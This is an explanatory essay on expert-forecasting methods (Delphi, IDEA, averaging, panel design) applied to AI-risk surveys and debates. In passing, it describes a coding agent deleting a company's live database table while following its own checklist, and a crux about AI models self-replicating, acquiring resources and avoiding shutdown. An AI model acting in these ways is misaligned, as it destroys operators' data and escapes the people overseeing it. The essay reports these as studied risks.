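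Other work with the protocol suggests the same. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* reports that IDEA did well in early studies against prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* (2022), by researchers who helped develop the protocol, reports that it has helped experts predict which research findings other scientists could replicate.

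Different goals probably account for part of the conflict with the older results. The groups in Campbell's study and in Dalkey's first comparison had to agree on a figure, while the reef participants went back to private estimates. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, offer another explanation, based on the pattern of the first answers. They treat open discussion as giving some members more influence than others. Suppose the true value is 15 and five members answer 10, 12, 15, 20 and 1,000. Their mean is 211. If discussion gives one member a third of the weight and the group's mean the rest, the result moves closer to 15 unless that member said 1,000. In that case the result gets so much worse that the average squared error over the five possible cases is larger than if nobody had talked.

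Almaatouq and colleagues then reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Unequal influence tended to help when the first answers included a few very large ones, and equal influence worked better when they did not. When a panel estimates the year a technology will arrive, one member may say 2400. Percentages cannot exceed 100, so a single extreme answer usually distorts their average less. The electricity panel therefore has less to gain from unequal influence during discussion, and more to gain from finding out what each member knows.

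In the discussion, the group learns that the member who wrote 3 per cent had read "AI-assisted" to mean that an AI system would carry out the whole attack alone. The former electricity worker explains the shared software. Another member points out that engineers can still operate much of the equipment by hand, which would make a day-long blackout less likely. The worker had not given that enough weight.

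### Revising alone and taking the average

After the discussion, the five members write new estimates of 6, 10, 12, 15 and 30 per cent. The median has risen from 8 to 12, and the mean from 13.6 to 14.6. This time the members have moved towards each other because of what they learned. If the organiser had asked for a show of hands, the worker, who still privately thinks the group underestimates the risk, might have said 15 to end the meeting.

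Members can also change too little. The reef participants changed their best estimates on a median of only three questions each, and Hemming and colleagues concluded that they had anchored on their first answers. But holding firm can also be a good sign. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (2015) proposes that when a crowd shares a bias, researchers can use the people who resist social influence to improve its estimate. In Dalkey's data, those who held firm were more accurate on average. Someone may hold firm because they know more or because they didn't read the other members' reasons. A facilitator can usually find out which by asking anyone whose estimate hasn't changed which argument on the other side they found strongest.

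The last step is to combine the estimates, and the choice of average determines how much a dissenter's estimate counts. Students in a study by Lorenz and colleagues estimated the number of assaults in Switzerland in 2006, which was 9,272. The ordinary mean of their first guesses was 135,051, because a few guesses were enormous. The median was 4,000. The geometric mean, which multiplies n estimates together and takes the nth root, was the closest at 6,039, and it was generally an accurate summary of the students' answers.

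The choice of average matters just as much for very small probabilities. Suppose four people put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent. The mean is 2.8 per cent, the median 0.55 and the geometric mean 0.32, so a headline figure could vary almost ninefold without anyone changing their mind. The mean mostly reflects the highest estimate. The geometric mean gives low estimates as much influence as high ones, and a single estimate of zero would make it zero. The Swiss results can't show which average to use, because they come from questions where the largest guesses were plainly wrong. The organiser should therefore choose the average before seeing the estimates and publish every estimate alongside it.

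Giving extra weight to apparent experts may not make a group's estimates more accurate. In the reef study, neither years of experience nor self-rated knowledge predicted participants' accuracy. Dalkey likewise found that students who rated themselves most competent did no better than the whole group.

A set of best guesses also doesn't show how unsure each person is. When Dalkey asked students for low, middle and high figures and combined the resulting ranges, the spread was about three times as wide as that of their best guesses alone. Members of the electricity panel who wrote 10 and 12 may seem to agree, but each might also find anything from 2 to 40 plausible.

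### Known answers and forecasts for 2030

Most of this evidence comes from questions whose answers the researchers already knew. These include Dalkey's questions about telephones, Frey and van de Rijt's about shapes and paintings, Lorenz and colleagues' about crime figures, and many of the tasks that Almaatouq and colleagues reanalysed. Campbell's students and the reef participants made real forecasts, but only months ahead. Dalkey thought that short-term predictions spread and converged much like almanac answers, but he wanted better-controlled experiments to confirm it.

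The findings about how people treat each other's answers should carry over best. Members can move towards a median, copy early speakers and grow more confident whether or not anyone knows the truth. These effects may be stronger for forecasts about 2030, because members have less knowledge of their own to rely on.

The gains in accuracy are less likely to carry over. In Dalkey's account, they depended on information that students had but had not used, such as a rough idea of Africa's population and wealth. Members of the electricity panel know useful things about software and power stations, but nobody has comparable background knowledge about how attackers and AI systems will develop over several years. Breaking the question into parts can help. Members can look up, or ask someone to measure, how many companies use the same remote-access software and how long engineers need to restore power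 by hand. Feedback and discussion are more likely to improve estimates of these quantities than of the overall probability.

### How many rounds, and how far apart

The first revision seems to bring most of the gain. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* reports on groups of six who estimated proportions over three rounds. On a scale of 0 to 100, the median error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after people first saw each other's answers, and then only to 9.8 in the third round. Dalkey's groups got worse after their second round. Together, these results suggest that a third round needs a specific reason, such as someone having checked a fact since the second. These were again questions with known answers, and no comparable test exists for long-range forecasts.

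Groups also lose members with every extra round. The reef study invited 305 people, of whom 101 agreed to take part, 76 gave first estimates and 58 finished. Most who left said they were too busy. Their first estimates had been about as accurate as everyone else's, so their departure did not bias the results. Hemming and colleagues recommend recruiting 10 to 12 people per group to allow for losses.

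On a contested subject, drop-out can look like persuasion. If the former electricity worker leaves after the first round, the mean of the first estimates falls from 13.6 to 7 per cent without anyone changing their mind. An organiser should measure change only among people who answered in both rounds, and report the first estimates of those who left. Members who feel outnumbered may be more likely to leave, so it's worth asking people who leave why they did.

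How often members see each other's work also matters. In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) asked groups of three to find the shortest route through a set of points. Depending on the group, members saw each other's routes in every round, only in some rounds, or never. Groups that always shared had better routes on average than groups that never shared, but found the best route less often because members explored fewer alternatives. Groups that shared intermittently did well on both measures, and improved most when members saw each other's work after a period apart.

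An earlier experiment had the opposite result. In Connolly and Jessup's *The Effects of Interaction Frequency on the Productivity and Satisfaction*, groups of three typed solutions to their university's parking problem for 40 minutes. Groups that exchanged files every two minutes produced more original ideas than groups that exchanged them every ten, 29.6 on average compared with 16.7, and about twice as many critical comments. Connolly and Jessup had expected the groups with less frequent exchanges to do better. Members of the groups with frequent exchanges also felt more hurried and interrupted. There were only seven groups of each kind, and those with frequent exchanges did not significantly outperform three people who worked alone and pooled their lists.

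The tasks may explain the difference. Another person's suggestion can prompt a new idea for a list, but it can also stop someone from looking for a completely different route. A panel does both kinds of work, so it might exchange ideas quickly while listing ways an attack could fail, then give members several days alone to work out what those ways imply for the probability. This is a guess about how the two experiments' results combine, since neither involved forecasting. The reef study spaced its steps this way, with two weeks for the first estimates and five weeks for the whole process. Hemming and colleagues think a two-day workshop could replace it, but members would then have less time to look things up.

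### When to stop

An organiser can stop when estimates no longer change or when members agree. Bolger and colleagues describe Delphi panels as typically continuing until there is little or no change between rounds. Under that rule, a panel that settles into two camps at 5 and 40 per cent has finished, and its result is a split. If the organiser is waiting for agreement, the same panel has to go on. Members soon realise the quickest way to finish is to give in, and the former electricity worker would face that pressure alone.

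Even so, rules that demand agreement are common. According to Hemming and colleagues, the International Union for Conservation of Nature and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change both call for consensus when groups of experts make judgements, but give little or no advice on how to reach it. Consensus can be useful when an institution has to act on a single figure, but averaging the estimates also produces one, without asking anyone to abandon their view.

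Estimates may be stable because members have stopped reading, so stability alone doesn't prove that a panel has finished its work. A stricter rule is to stop when estimates have barely moved and the last round produced no new reason, fact or test. In the electricity example, the discussion turned up two new facts, so another round is worthwhile if somebody can find out how widely companies use the software. Otherwise, members would only be reacting to each other's numbers again.

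For some questions, one round is enough. Dalkey found that students' first-round answers were more accurate when they were close together and the group as a whole felt confident. On 15 such questions, the median was typically within about 15 per cent of the truth. He suggested skipping the second round for these questions, because a group that is already accurate can only get worse. Agreement and confidence are useful signs of accuracy only before members have seen each other's answers. In Lorenz and colleagues' study, feedback brought students' answers closer together and made the students more confident, but not more accurate. Agreement and confidence can also be misleading when panel members have all read the same report.

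If the electricity panel stops with estimates between 6 and 30 per cent, its organiser can record what members still disagree about. The former electricity worker thinks restoring power by hand would take engineers days, and the others think it would take hours. An emergency drill at one company would give them a better idea of who is right.

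## Anonymous expert rounds on AI risk

Saeri and colleagues asked a panel of 272 members about 24 AI risks, ranging from biased hiring software to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. The invented electricity panel, by comparison, had five members and one question. The study's core team of five researchers worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. Panel members answered online and never met. The researchers published their scales, their data and a selection of members' comments, so outsiders can see in some detail how anonymous rounds work on this subject.

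### Who answered, and about what

The researchers found members in four ways. They emailed people from a database of conference attendees and authors, asked participants to nominate colleagues, put up a public form where anyone could volunteer, and approached others through their professional networks. Members needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. The researchers invited 826 people through the database and nominations, and 163 of them (20 per cent) completed the survey. They could not track response rates for the public form or professional networks. Of the members who named a workplace, 102 worked at universities, 12 in government and only nine at companies that build the most advanced AI.

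Each member rated only the risks they claimed to know, so 163 rated AI's lack of transparency, 84 rated weapons and cyberattacks, and 34 rated environmental harm. This rule spares a specialist in biased software from guessing about viruses, but a different group judged each risk, so a ranking of the 24 risks partly reflects differences between the groups. All 272 members also picked the three risks that concerned them most, which avoided this problem. Overreliance on AI came eighth on that list but twentieth when its own specialists rated its severity. No more than 27 per cent of members picked any one risk.

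Members gave their probabilities for each risk in two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and companies add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make the efforts that are worth the cost. Members then gave 28 ratings per risk, covering how vulnerable seven kinds of actor were to it, how responsible each was for dealing with it, and how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy were. The average member claimed to know about eight risks, and so had more than 200 ratings to give in addition to the probabilities. To reduce the work, the researchers pre-filled the second and third rounds with each member's earlier answers. Of the 272 members, 214 (79 per cent) finished all three rounds.

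Between rounds, members saw histograms of everyone's answers, which can show two camps that a median would hide. They could also read the anonymous comments and summaries, at least some of which an AI model had written. According to the summary on misalignment, some experts thought AI lacked goals of its own, so any harm would come from human values built into the model. One member objected that this took the word "goal" too literally, and gave the example of a coding agent that deletes a table from a company's live database while working through its own checklist. Such an agent is pursuing a subtask that conflicts with what the company wants, whether or not it has anything like a mind. Other members could check this version of the claim against real incidents, which they couldn't do with a claim about whether machines have minds.

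### What moved between rounds

The paper gives no figure for how much ratings changed between rounds, but its supplement quotes members who changed their answers. One member first rated schools and universities as minimally vulnerable to the risks of many AI systems interacting, then switched to highly vulnerable after reading the others' comments. This member reasoned that tutoring and grading programs could pass errors to each other and leak student records, and that schools vary widely in how well they can supervise software.

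At least seven of the quoted members describe raising a rating of vulnerability or responsibility, and none clearly describes lowering any rating. This is poor evidence of which way the panel moved, because the researchers chose only three to five comments per risk and looked for clarity and variety. At least one other member revised severity scores for competition between AI developers after reading the comments, reasoning that such competition can lead to catastrophes when companies cut corners on safety. That member's comment includes no figures.

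Unchanged answers are hard to interpret too. The form already showed members' earlier answers, so a member who read every comment and kept the same ratings left the same record as one who clicked through without reading. Some members had clearly read the comments. One wrote that holding regulators responsible for AI-assisted fraud was like holding judges responsible for crimes, since a regulator's job is to make someone else fix the problem. This member kept a rating of "minimally responsible", although the panel's median rating for regulators was "highly" or "primarily" responsible for most risks. Readers could use the public data to work out how much such arguments persuaded other members, counting only those who answered in both rounds.

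### Agreement at the ends of the scale

Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as agreed when at least 90 per cent of answers fell within one point of the median and a large enough share fell exactly on it (more than 60 per cent according to the methods section, more than 50 per cent according to the supplement). Members agreed on 81 per cent of actor-risk pairings with a median of 5 ("extremely vulnerable"), but on only 14 per cent of those with a median of 3.

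Part of that contrast is arithmetic. The median can be 5 only if at least half the members chose 5, but it can be 3 when 40 per cent chose 1 or 2, only 20 per cent chose 3, and 40 per cent chose 4 or 5. (The one-point margin has the opposite effect, because it covers three answers around a median of 3 and only two around a median of 5.) A median near the middle of the scale can therefore mean that everyone sees a moderate risk or that the panel has split, and members have to look at the histogram to find out which.

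The experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues conclude that Delphi exposes such disagreements without resolving them, and suggest that adversarial collaboration might do better.

Disputes about responsibility may need a different kind of panel. In 1970 Murray Turoff proposed the Policy Delphi, a method designed to bring out the strongest opposing views on a policy rather than reach agreement. Members rate each proposal separately for desirability and feasibility, so they can see whether they disagree about what they want or about what would work. Saeri and colleagues asked for a single rating of responsibility, and noted afterwards that they had not separated who could act, who should act and whose failure to act would make the difference. The member who compared regulators to judges may have been answering a different part of that question from everyone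 else.

### Ten per cent and 0.3 per cent

Under business as usual, Saeri and colleagues' panel members gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives a figure about 70 times lower from the institute's own expert panel, 0.3 per cent by 2030, but the two panels were asked about very different events.

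The question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* concerned an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive, or about 800 million, die within five years. Saeri and colleagues' top level of harm starts at one million deaths, and a risk can also reach it through any of nine other kinds of harm. One example on the scale is "multiple countries without power", which would arguably have covered the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal if AI had caused it.

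Members' comments show that the financial threshold of 100 billion dollars could be read in several ways. One pointed out that if a million software engineers earning 100,000 dollars each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole were flourishing. Another apparently spread the threshold over five years, at 20 billion dollars a year, and judged that AI-assisted financial scams had already passed it. A third asked whether to count all harm from AI or only the extra harm compared with a world without it. None of these readings is plainly wrong, but a member who adds up five years of fraud will reach a much higher probability than one who pictures a single disaster.

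| | Saeri and colleagues | Forecasting Research Institute, global catastrophe | Forecasting Research Institute, major harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest event that counts | A million deaths, 100 billion dollars lost, or comparable harm of eight other kinds | Death of more than 10% of people within five years | 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage |
| Causes covered | One category of AI risk at a time | Any direct AI cause | Any AI-driven event |
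| Panel | Specialists in AI risk, rating their own fields | Computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists | The same |
| Average used | Mean | Median | Median |
| Result | Over 10% for 18 risks by late 2030 | 0.3% by 2030 | 62% by 2050 |

A few very high estimates raise a mean much more than a median. The members in Saeri and colleagues' study disagreed sharply about the worst outcomes, so the mean estimates may be well above what a typical member believed.

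The estimates also depend on the scenario. Under business as usual, members were to assume no new safeguards, whereas forecasters who are not given a scenario can allow for whatever governments and companies do once the danger becomes clear. When members in Saeri and colleagues' study assumed pragmatic mitigations instead, the figure for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5 to about 12 per cent, and that for competition between AI developers fell from about 17 to 7. Similarly, the institute's median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08 per cent if AI progress is slow and 1 per cent if it is rapid.

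The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes a panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. Many of the experts do not work mainly on risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers. They add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

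The institute also asked about major harm using the same 100-billion-dollar figure, which helps separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of the panel. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance of such an event by 2050. If one does happen, the experts gave a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 16 per cent by 2031, which is close to many of Saeri and colleagues' figures. Most of the seventyfold gap therefore seems to come from the definition of catastrophe.

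Some of the difference remains, though. The 16 per cent estimate covers every way AI could cause the event and requires only 50 deaths, while the 21.5 per cent estimate covers a single category of risk. The rest could come from the more worried panel, the use of means, the intangible harms on Saeri and colleagues' scale or members who added up losses over five years. Neither study was designed to separate these explanations. Superforecasters are usually less worried than experts, but at this lower threshold those on the institute's panel gave a slightly higher probability of major harm by 2050, at 70 per cent.

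Combining the 18 figures into one would also be a mistake. If each of the 18 risks had a 10 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 per cent. If they all happened together or not at all, it would be 10 per cent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. Their categories also overlap, and they acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under either weapons or dangerous capabilities.

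Much of this detail is easy to miss. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public summary, begins its list of results by stating that 18 risks "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes" and explains "catastrophic" only further down. A reader who stops at the first line could think it means something closer to the institute's 800 million deaths.

### Estimating cyber risk one factor at a time

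A panel can find its disagreements more easily if it splits a forecast into parts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) does this for cyberattacks. It describes nine kinds of attack and calculates the yearly damage from each by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. It uses MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, to divide the chance of success into steps, such as getting into the system.

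Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change these factors for one of the nine attacks. They based their estimates on what an AI system could do on Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking skill. The experts gave estimates with ranges, discussed their disagreements with the help of a facilitator, and then estimated again. The estimates can be reused for better AI systems because the panel has already said what a higher score would mean.

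Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, identify this procedure as the IDEA protocol. They also note that numbers make a model easier to correct. If a panel expects AI to multiply the damage by ten and yearly loss figures show no effect, reviewers know to recheck the model.

Experts' totals alone don't show where they disagree. Suppose one expert expects 100 groups to make five attempts each per year, with one attempt in 20 succeeding and each success costing a million dollars. The yearly damage comes to 25 million dollars. A second expert doubles every figure and gets 400 million. Their totals differ by a factor of 16 although each assumption differs only by a factor of two, and a facilitator who saw only the totals might have them argue about the wrong thing. Experts can also reach the same estimate from different assumptions, like the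 two forecasters who both said 20 per cent while one imagined fraud and the other a pandemic.

The nine experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. Their estimates also diverged more when the AI was assumed to solve harder tasks, and some experts were far more confident in their ranges than others.

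A facilitator who wants to start with the widest disagreement should compare estimates as ratios. An expert who puts the chance of success at 10 per cent will forecast ten times as much damage as one who puts it at 1 per cent. The gap between estimates of 100 and 300 attackers looks larger but changes the forecast only threefold.

The panel was small and covered a single kind of attack, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They say they published the numbers so that other experts could pinpoint where they disagree. That is a reasonable aim for a first attempt, though it is less demanding than accuracy.

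*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) separates two sources of spread in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier forecasts of AI progress. About half of the spread came from differences between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. An analyst who interviewed only one expert would therefore miss about half of it, however frank that expert was.

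### Panels of language models

Recruiting nine specialists for every kind of attack would take a long time, so Murray and colleagues also had language models act as experts with assigned personas. In a comparison with the human panel, the models' probability estimates closely followed the humans'. But the models often estimated that AI would make much less difference to the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than the humans did, and the gap in total risk grew as the tasks got harder. The models' estimates were also less uncertain, especially for more capable AI, where the human experts disagreed most. One human expert then checked all the models' figures for implausible values.

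Close agreement among simulated experts is weak evidence that they are right. If the same model plays every part, the personas share its training data and any mistakes that come with it. An organiser can test whether the personas add anything by asking each one the same question several times. If one persona's answers vary as much as answers from different personas do, the extra personas are adding noise.

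The Forecasting Research Institute uses different models instead of the personas that Murray and colleagues used. Its dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), takes the four highest-scoring models on an index of AI capabilities, with no more than one from each family. Each model forecasts separately, with no discussion, and the dashboard reports the median. In September 2026, the median forecast was a 0.47 per cent chance by 2030, and a 6 per cent chance by 2050, of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 per cent of people. The institute's human experts, asked a similar question a few months earlier, gave 0.3 and 2 per cent.

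For 2050, the four models' forecasts ran from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent, with a median of 6. That median implies that three of the forecasts were between about 4.5 and 7.5 per cent, while Anthropic's Opus 5 gave 1.5. Fable 5.1, also from Anthropic, was among the three higher forecasts, so models from the same developer did not necessarily agree.

Despite these differences, the models are not independent. All four came from two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, and companies train their models on much of the same public text. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of *r*, averaging *n* of them is as good as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. For illustration, with a correlation of 0.5, four models would be equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and a hundred would be equivalent to just under two. The models may also have read the human forecasts that the institute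 publishes, in which case their agreement with human experts would confirm very little.

Organisers can measure how correlated the models' errors are by checking whether the models miss in the same direction on the same questions, using questions with known answers. The institute reports that in July 2026 a model reached parity with superforecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench. That is a strong result, but a benchmark can score only settled questions, so it is better evidence about forecasts for next year than about forecasts for 2050. ForecastBench also measures how accurate a model is on its own, not how much a second or third model adds.

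One clear advantage of models over human panels is that they don't get tired. Saeri and colleagues kept to 24 broad categories because finer ones would have overburdened their panel members. AIRO, by contrast, has each model repeat its forecast under different assumptions. When each model assumed that AI capabilities in six months would be at the 75th percentile of its own expectations, its forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

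An organiser with only a few hours of specialists' time could use models in the same way to find which assumptions change a forecast most, then ask the specialists about those assumptions. The specialists would need to write down their own estimates first, because seeing the models' figures may anchor them.

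## Sustained debate between people worried and unworried about AI

Saeri and colleagues suggested that adversarial collaboration might resolve disputes that anonymous rounds only expose. The Forecasting Research Institute had already held two long debates on AI risk. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters tried to persuade each other about threats to humanity. In 2023 it brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI to argue for eight weeks.

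### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters, some of them superforecasters and others specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, disease or other dangers. They forecast in four stages: first alone, then in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then in merged teams containing both, and finally after each team saw another team's forecasts and reasoning. The organisers rewarded persuasive reasoning, which gave members a motive to explain their forecasts as well as to make accurate ones.

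The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12 and 2.13 per cent. Experts also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for nuclear war and engineered disease, but the gap was much wider for AI, and months of teamwork had done little to narrow it.

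Critics quoted in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) replied that the two sides had never engaged properly. The writer Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about extinction and could not absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Damien Laird wrote that teams posted fewer comments and messages as the tournament went on. If these critics were right, participants only skimmed each other's arguments, and a longer, better-run debate might still change minds.

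### Eight weeks of paired calls

Rosenberg and colleagues designed the 2023 study partly to test that objection. The journal Risk Analysis published a version of it in December 2025. They recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. The other 11 participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to give more than 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of this second group.

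"Sceptic" is a relative term here. One member of that group wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps the population below a million or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year. Saeri and colleagues' survey used a far lower threshold of a million deaths.

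The sceptics began by reading essays making the case for worry. Members then wrote forecasts and reasons on a private forum, where moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and stepped in when an exchange turned hostile. Every two weeks, each member had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views, then looked for possible cruxes. The sceptics could also question specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried member 31, so the sceptics, at least, seem to have had enough time to think.

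At the end, members wrote down the three best arguments on each side, and each group's summary of the other side mostly matched that side's own. Worried members knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and distrusted long arguments without evidence. Sceptics knew that the worried members thought it hard to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and expected competition to make companies careless.

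However, the sceptics' account of the worried case left out one argument. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the worried members' own list began with the claim that humanity will survive only if many things go right. Some members also complained that the other group misunderstood them. Listing an opponent's arguments is a fair test of having listened, but a list can still omit the assumption that the arguments depend on.

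### Who moved, and why

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried members, median | 25% | 20% |
| Worried members, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The sceptics' median rose, but their mean fell, mainly because the least sceptical of them lowered their estimate from 3 per cent to 2. The group could therefore appear to have become more or less worried, depending on which average is reported.

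Six worried members lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three cited the response of governments and the public, or regulation they now expected, and one of these three went from 60 to 30 per cent partly for this reason. GPT-4 had come out just before the project began, and politicians had started to talk about AI risk. A fourth member had found evidence that modern humans did less damage to other human species than the member had assumed. Only a fifth, who went from 65 to 55 per cent, explicitly credited the discussions, which had made it seem more plausible that AI could take control without killing everybody. The sixth gave no reason.

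Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. One sceptic doubled a tiny forecast because most other people's were higher, the same kind of reaction to numbers that Dalkey and Lorenz saw. Another gave the sort of reason a debate is supposed to produce, moving from 0.4 to 1.1 per cent after thinking about a period in which AI systems gain control over people without yet being clearly superior to them.

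The study had no comparison group that forecast twice without debating. Some change in the forecasts was likely anyway, since people chosen for extreme views often give slightly less extreme answers when asked again. The five-point fall in the worried group's median is therefore weak evidence that the sceptics persuaded anyone.

The most instructive change came from a sceptic whose initial forecast was 0.000001 per cent. During a call, the sceptic guessed there was about a 50 per cent chance that events in the next seven years would change the forecast, almost certainly upwards. The sceptic realised that the forecast must therefore already be too low, and multiplied it by ten.

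The reasoning is sound because a person's forecast should equal the average of the forecasts they might make later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who thinks there is an even chance they will forecast 1 per cent in 2030 cannot consistently forecast less than 0.5 per cent today. For the same reason, a sceptic at 0.1 per cent cannot expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching 1 per cent, so no question that resolves by 2030 can seem very important to them now.

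### Measuring a crux

Members and moderators proposed about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned 33 of them into questions that members answered in about ten minutes each, and gave four questions about an hour. For each question, members estimated the chance that an event would happen and the chance of an existential catastrophe if it did. The researchers then used the averaging rule to calculate the chance of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

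They then scored each question by its value of information, which measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer. Let U be the existential catastrophe and C the crux event:

value of information = P(C) × KL(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U if not C), P(U))

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the distance between a new forecast *p* and an old forecast *q*:

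KL(*p*, *q*) = *p* × log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) × log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

The divergence, calculated with base-ten logarithms, is the expected loss in score from keeping the old forecast when the new one is right. A forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because many forecasts were very small, and a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent often matters more than one from 15 to 18 per cent.

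Their own illustration is a worried member who puts the catastrophe at 25 per cent and a crux at 20 per cent. If the crux event happens, the forecast falls to 6.2 per cent, and if it doesn't, the forecast rises to 29.7. These figures are consistent, since 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 comes to 25. The calculation then has three steps:

- If the event happens, the divergence is 0.062 × log(0.062/0.25) + 0.938 × log(0.938/0.75) = 0.0536.
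- If it does not, the divergence is 0.297 × log(0.297/0.25) + 0.703 × log(0.703/0.75) = 0.0025.
- Weighting these by 0.2 and 0.8 gives a value of information of 0.0127.

That number is hard to interpret on its own, so the researchers compare it with the value of a crystal ball that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone at 25 per cent, the crystal ball has a one-in-four chance of moving the forecast to 100 per cent and a three-in-four chance of moving it to zero. Its value is 0.25 × log(1/0.25) + 0.75 × log(1/0.75), or 0.244. The crux is worth about 5 per cent of that.

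For half of the worried members, at least one question on the list did roughly this well or better. The sceptics' best questions did better, with a median of 9.5 per cent of the crystal ball's value. A sceptic whose forecast was 1 per cent would get about that much from a crux with a 20 per cent chance of happening, if the forecast would rise to 3.37 per cent when it happened and fall to 0.41 per cent when it did not. This is a good crux by the researchers' measure, but even if the event happened, the sceptic's forecast would still be below the lowest starting forecast among the worried members, which was 4 per cent, and far below the rest.

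The value-of-information measure also gives low scores to alarming events that a person thinks very unlikely. If AI systems caused two separate disasters by 2030 that killed large and growing numbers of people, the median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1 to 1.3 per cent. But the median sceptic gave this only a 0.25 per cent chance, so its value of information was close to zero. Rosenberg and colleagues list such events separately as "red flags", which seems right, because a government deciding what to watch for should care about them even if nobody expects them.

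### The best shared crux

A question can be informative to both sides without bringing them together. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore used another measure, the value of discrimination, for pairs made up of one sceptic and one worried member. They measure the disagreement between forecasts *a* and *b* by adding the divergences in both directions:

disagreement = KL(*a*, *b*) + KL(*b*, *a*)

value of discrimination = disagreement now − [P(C) × disagreement if C + P(not C) × disagreement if not C]

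A positive value means the pair expect to disagree less once they know the answer. The two members usually assign different probabilities to the crux itself, so the researchers combine them by converting each to odds, multiplying the odds and taking the square root.

In an ideal case, one person puts the probability of extinction at 1 per cent and another at 40 per cent, but both would put it at 90 per cent if AI sets off explosive economic growth by 2030 and below 1 per cent if it doesn't. They disagree only about how likely that growth is, so almost all of their disagreement will disappear by 2030, when they will know whether it happened.

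No real question came close. The best one was about METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. Members forecast whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could work out how to copy themselves without help, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers illustrate the result with a typical pair they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, gave this a 15 per cent chance, and Yael gave it 31.5 per cent. Combining their odds gives a chance of 22.17 per cent.

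| | Blake's forecast | Yael's forecast | Gap in points | Disagreement (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.4928 |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.6961 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.4010 |

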